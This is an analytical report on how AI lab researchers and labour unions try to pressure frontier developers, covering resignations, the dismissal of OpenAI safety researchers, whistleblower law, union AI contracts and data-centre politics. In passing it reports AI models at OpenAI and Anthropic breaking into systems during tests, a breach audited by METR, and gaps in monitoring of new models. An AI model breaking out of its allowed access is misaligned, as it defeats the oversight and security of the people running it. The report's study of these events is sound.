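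Leike and another senior researcher, John Schulman, joined Anthropic, while Sutskever founded his own company. They took their expertise with them, so competitors gained some of whatever OpenAI lost. Those who remained at OpenAI had fewer allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also resigned, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. The resignations didn't stop OpenAI from releasing more capable models.

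Some departures have concerned consumer products rather than catastrophic risk. In February 2026 an OpenAI researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users. News emerged the same week that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

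Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a much larger audience. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. In October the speaker of New York City's council invited him to testify on proposed AI safeguards (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

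Coxon lost his bargaining power with Anthropic when he left, but leaving made him more convincing to everyone else. He had spent three years building models at the two companies he criticised, and he gave up a well-paid job to criticise them. He also spoke when people were already alarmed, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their models that summer. A later resignation may attract much less attention. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's posts, but Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and might have written the essay anyway.

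Researchers sometimes win concessions without leaving. International Business Times, summarising an Axios report, says they are pushing executives towards stronger safety measures. It cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to drop plans for another $25 million in political spending as an example of their political influence.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

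OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the AI safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the specific violations or link them to METR.

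Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for such investigations while this one was under way. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with other companies, and says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

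Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed them after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Disappearing messages could suggest concealment, but many people who work with sensitive information use them for security.

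Both accounts may be partly true. A researcher could break an information rule in good faith, especially if the rule was new or unclear. Without details of the alleged violations, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was punishing carelessness or getting rid of critics. Either way, colleagues who don't know what is allowed have a reason to avoid outside auditors. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with these auditors and to keep its promise to give them access similar to an employee's.

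The case resembles OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document about safety with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October about the latest dismissals. They asked the company to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. Constantin reports that they also raised a warning that two employees had given executives months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time.

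### What the law protects

US law sometimes protects employees who act together without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop. But they were protesting their own working conditions, so the ruling may not help AI researchers who walk out over a danger to the public.

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, but mostly in particular circumstances. Because Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, federal law protects its employees if they report that it has misled shareholders, for example about a failed safety test. That protection does not cover an employee who thinks a lawful project is reckless.

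California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to what AI researchers need. It forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so someone who trains models may not be covered. It protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, not to journalists or outside auditors such as METR, so it would not have protected what the three OpenAI researchers told METR even if they had been reporting a danger.

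Non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of an employer, can silence people whom whistleblower laws don't cover. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept such terms for life or risk losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from it. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to abandon such terms, accept anonymous reports and tolerate open criticism. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses their letter alongside Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

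DeepMind kept its own lifelong ban for much longer. Liguori, who made the contract public, told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause. British law limits the clause, because a contract can't prevent disclosures that whistleblower law protects. A former researcher could still tell a regulator about a serious danger to public safety. But few people would want to go to court to find out what the law protects, and the clause could still deter former researchers from saying that a company was moving too fast.

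### When AI does more of the research

Staff who leave can slow a company only if it needs their work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. People also choose experiments, interpret results and decide what to build next, so this figure doesn't mean Claude does 80% of the research.

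Suppose 100 researchers need 12 months to finish a model and 40 of them leave. The table shows how long the work would take if AI could do part of it without supervision and the other 60 carried on as before.

| Share of the work AI does alone | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 3 months |
| 80% | 13 months | 1 month |
| 95% | 12.2 months | About a week |

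But if every AI agent needs a researcher to direct it, 40% of the agents stand idle when 40% of the researchers leave, and the delay is eight months no matter how much code the agents write. The delay would be shorter if the remaining researchers could each direct more agents. Employees' leverage therefore depends more on how many agents one person can manage than on the share of code that AI writes.

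Companies are trying to reduce their need for people. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. In the discussion of the cross-company pledge, its author says people there generally still think a walk-out would slow developers down, but accepts that the chance to affect them greatly may be disappearing.

Timing is a serious problem for conditional pledges to resign. Researchers are most likely to agree to leave over an extremely dangerous model, but by the time one exists, AI may be able to finish the work without them. A pledge with an earlier trigger would give researchers more leverage, but fewer would sign it.

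Public warnings may remain useful for longer, because they depend on what employees know rather than how much work they do. A company that no longer needed most of its researchers would still have reason to fear a few who had seen a failed safety test. But if AI systems also ran the tests and wrote the reports, fewer people would be able to notice that something was wrong.

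## Unions outside the AI industry

AI researchers may lose leverage as AI does more of their work, but the same progress gives people in other jobs a reason to organise. Most union members work for employers that use AI rather than build it. Their unions could affect frontier developers by negotiating contracts that limit how employers use AI, lobbying for laws, and setting the terms on which their members build data centres.

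### What unions have won in contracts

The union contracts of Hollywood's writers and actors have some of the most detailed AI clauses. In 2023, film and television writers went on strike for five months and won a contract that stops studios from crediting AI as a writer or using it to undercut minimum pay. The contract also lets writers, not studios, decide whether to use AI in their own work, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026).

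The writers' union, WGA, says its 2026 contract keeps these rules until May 2030 and adds one on training data. A studio that sells scripts to another company to train a commercial AI system must tell the union and, if the union asks, discuss the deal, including any payment to writers. It doesn't need the union's consent. In the contract text WGA published, the rule covers only sales to unaffiliated companies, so it apparently wouldn't apply if Amazon's film studio gave scripts to Amazon's own AI developers.

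The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also negotiated limits on "synthetics", AI-generated performers who don't resemble any identifiable actor. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms. Studios say they don't intend to give a human role to a synthetic unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. They must notify the union and bargain first. If they break these rules, the union can ask an arbitrator for more than an actor would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that the two sides left "significant additional value" undefined, so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means.

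The same contract stops studios from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if the actor could have refused the work. Video-game actors won a similar right in 2025. A union of AI researchers could ask for a clause like this, barring the developer from using AI agents to do strikers' work. That would restore some of the leverage researchers are losing to automation, though a developer close to automating its research would have a strong reason to refuse.

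The NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Politico's journalists used their contract's provisions to force the company into arbitration after it introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and managers dismantled the tools. At the video-game company ZeniMax, managers must notify the union and negotiate before they introduce new AI tools. ZeniMax belongs to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, but the clause applies only at ZeniMax.

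All these contracts limit employers' use of AI without limiting what developers may build. Politico's journalists got rid of at most two or three products at one newsroom, and the models underlying such products remained on sale to everyone else.

### What limits on use cost a developer

Union contracts could slow frontier development if they reduced developers' revenue enough. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Axios reports that unions represent 11.2% of American workers, but only 4.4% of those in computer jobs and 1.1% of those in finance.

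A rough estimate of the share of revenue lost is

0.8 × *u* × *c* × *r*

where *u* is the share of business use by workers with a union, *c* is the share of those workers whose contracts have strict AI clauses, and *r* is how much the clauses reduce use. The values of *c* and *r* in the table are guesses.

| Case | *u* | *c* | *r* | Revenue lost | Loss per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use concentrated in computer jobs | 4.4% | 50% | 20% | 0.4% | $59 million |
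| Use spread evenly across all jobs | 11.2% | 50% | 20% | 0.9% | $151 million |
| Every union contract bans AI | 11.2% | 100% | 100% | 9.0% | $1.5 billion |

If revenue were growing by 10% a month, Anthropic would make up even the largest of these losses in about a month. It could also sell the unused computing power to other customers whenever demand exceeded its capacity.

The estimate would be higher for customers in much of Europe, where unions cover more workers. But unions are weakest in many of the jobs that use AI most. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, call this the "Great Mismatch" (Roosevelt Institute). Some agreements could increase AI use by making workers more comfortable with it. For example, the American Federation of Teachers runs a training programme for teachers with $23 million over five years from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *How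 Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025).

### Drivers, state laws and a pause

A law can apply to the many workplaces that have no union. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have run the most persistent campaign for one. They want a human "safety operator" in every autonomous vehicle. California's legislature passed a bill to require a human driver in self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later vetoed a second attempt. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters backed a bill that would also cover robotaxis, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the union's president, Sean O'Brien, was still campaigning for such rules in late October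 2026.

A Teamsters victory would do little to slow frontier developers, because driving systems are largely separate from general-purpose models. The campaign also shows how protecting jobs can conflict with safety. Paying a safety operator would cancel much of the saving from automation, so companies would put fewer autonomous vehicles on the road. If those vehicles crash less often than human drivers do, more people would die as a result. The Teamsters argue that driverless vehicles endanger the public, so the dispute depends partly on crash data.

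For safety advocates, unions had a more useful success in 2025, when they helped to defeat a proposal by Republicans in Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Teamsters called it a "power grab by Big Tech", and several other unions lobbied against it. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. The ban could have blocked SB 53, California's whistleblower law for AI safety staff, which passed in September.

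Unions deserve only part of the credit for the ban's defeat, because state officials from both parties and child-safety groups also opposed it. The dispute continued after the vote, and later that year President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to the Roosevelt Institute.

Unions have been much less united about a pause. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting all new data-centre construction in the United States until AI safeguards were in place. Several union leaders joined Sanders at a press conference in April. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, calling an AI race without guardrails "reckless and dangerous".

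But only two of the union leaders at the event explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). They came from National Nurses United, which endorsed the bill, and the flight attendants' union, which didn't. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, later said, "We did not call for the moratorium." In August, delegates of the public employees' union AFSCME went a little further, resolving that the union should "consider supporting" state and local moratoriums where appropriate (AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026)).

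Congress has not passed the Sanders bill, but some states have acted. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres in July 2026, and Texas paused new grid connections weeks later, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). The governors were responding to widespread public opposition rather than a united labour movement. In one national survey, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in March to 61% in July.

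### The unions that want data centres

Building-trades unions have fought these moratoriums because their members need the work. In May 2026 the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) urged its members, who number about 900,000, to lobby Congress against any ban on data-centre construction. Jacobin cites an industry estimate that union members do about a third of data-centre construction, three times their share of construction as a whole. In April, the building trades' main federation signed a labour agreement with OpenAI and Oracle covering a multibillion-dollar data-centre campus in Michigan.

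By September, some of these unions were campaigning alongside an AI developer. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose backers include OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, the IBEW and four other construction unions. The alliance plans campaigns in seven states to persuade officials to set standards for data centres instead of banning new ones.

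In theory, construction unions have more leverage over AI developers than most other groups do, but they do not want to use it. Every developer needs buildings, skilled electricians are hard to replace quickly, and the workers are already organised to act together. If they refused to build for any developer that rejected outside safety tests, rival developers would struggle to offset the effect.

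Construction workers have occasionally made such a sacrifice. From 1971 to 1974, a builders' union in New South Wales, Australia, refused to work on more than 40 projects that threatened parks, historic buildings or working-class neighbourhoods. These "green bans" saved much of The Rocks, a historic district of Sydney. A building boom made the bans easier on members, who could find other jobs. The union's national leaders then took over the state branch and removed the people who had organised the bans.

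An American union would face legal obstacles too. Federal law forbids most secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one business to change another's conduct. Electricians who struck against a building contractor to make OpenAI test its models would probably break this law. Developers could also turn to non-union builders, who already do about two-thirds of the work.

Withholding political support would be easier and legally safer. Bloomberg Law reports that construction unions often help companies win over local lawmakers and city councils. A non-union contractor can't easily provide that help, and a union is free to refuse it. These unions could therefore make their endorsement of a new data centre conditional on safety testing as well as wages. So far, their conditions have mostly concerned jobs and local costs.

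Stephen Lerner, who has organised workers for more than 50 years, argues that the building trades are misjudging their interests. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he notes that about 80% of American construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War and 11% do now. He says that building Washington's metro in the 1970s and 1980s kept union members busy on one huge project while non-union firms took over ordinary work. He expects the data centre boom to have the same effect and then end in a bust.

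If Lerner is right, the unions have a reason to turn against data centres, but they may do so too late. They would be most willing to after a bust, when developers had stopped building and no longer needed the unions' help.

This split makes it difficult for the AFL-CIO to support a pause, because doing so would mean opposing work that its construction members want. In a resolution at its June 2026 convention, it called for union labour on data-centre projects and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. The head of the flight attendants' union told Bloomberg Law that the resolution fell short.

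### Where the aims coincide

The broadest agreement between unions and safety groups is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Its signatories include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA, as well as PauseAI, religious organisations and conservative family groups.

The declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It also opposes AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. These demands would restrict work central to frontier AI development. A strict rule against self-improvement, for example, might forbid the plan that Mowshowitz sees as the core of Anthropic's business.

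The table compares the declaration with the AFL-CIO's convention programme, as summarised in North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

| Aim | AFL-CIO programme | Declaration | Likely effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give workers or the public a say over AI at work | Yes, through bargaining | Yes, through democratic support | Small, through lost sales |
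| Restrain AI monopolies | Yes | Yes | Uncertain, since more rivals could mean more racing |
| Protect whistleblowers and the right to refuse unsafe work | Yes | Not mentioned | Useful if the rules cover AI staff |
| Make developers liable for harm | Not listed | Yes | More reason to test models |
| Ban superintelligence for now | Not listed | Yes | Direct |
| Require an off-switch | Not listed | Yes | Direct |

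The AFL-CIO's programme includes "worker-centered AI safety guardrails", but it lists them under workplace health and safety. Its main AI demands concern job losses, surveillance, bargaining over new technology and creative workers' rights. When the convention took place three months after the declaration, the signatures had not led the federation as a whole to list catastrophic risk as a priority.

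Signing the declaration also commits an organisation to very little. The Future of Life Institute says signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. A union can sign without ever using its money or bargaining power to pursue a superintelligence ban.

Safety groups have supported unions' demands in return. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute signed a letter urging Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped lead the effort, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Other signatories included the AFT and Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws.

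Some union leaders take the worst dangers seriously. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes Weingarten as saying that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction". Her union's programme with OpenAI and Anthropic may give the union access to the companies, but also gives it something to lose in a dispute with them.

### Protecting jobs and preventing catastrophes

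Critics of these alliances argue that protecting jobs doesn't make AI safe. A model that helps nurses without replacing them could still help someone design a biological weapon. Dangerous behaviour can also appear before a product reaches a workplace. A rule on how employers use AI would not have prevented the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests, and it would not stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

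Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-backed think tank, told the *Washington Post* that the AFL-CIO's efforts to protect jobs would slow wage and economic growth. He would prefer unions to seek more help for workers who lose their jobs. If he is right, a safety group that supports strict limits on automation could be asking people to give up higher incomes for little reduction in catastrophic risk.

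Supporters of an alliance reply that safety groups have expertise and money but few voters. The AFL-CIO's unions represent nearly 15 million workers. If a state has 300,000 union members who vote, and 2% of them switch from one candidate to the other over AI, the margin changes by 12,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close race. A legislator who would ignore a letter from researchers might pay attention to that.

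Such a coalition could draw on public support for human oversight of AI. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters and found that more than eight in ten supported it. Respondents chose between opposing statements, which may have made support look stronger than it would be once voters heard about the drawbacks. The institute also spent $8 million on advertising in five states, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

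But union leaders can't make all their members vote the same way. "There is no single voice for labor," Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at Cornell University's Buffalo centre, told Bomey. Construction unions would also be asking their members to vote the other way on data centres. The votes are therefore most useful on questions where unions agree, such as whether states may regulate AI. Union-linked investors who file shareholder proposals on AI also have to deal with workers' conflicting interests, since an electrician's pension may depend on the boom that a teachers' union wants to restrain.

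The terms of a bargain between unions and safety groups matter as much as the number of voters behind it. Nichols describes the Sanders bill as a pause in construction until AI safeguards are in place, while Bloomberg Law describes those safeguards as rules for AI in the workplace. If rules on surveillance and layoffs were enough to end the pause, unions would have what they wanted and construction could resume without any new test for dangerous models. Safety groups would need to get such tests into the bill while the unions still needed their support.
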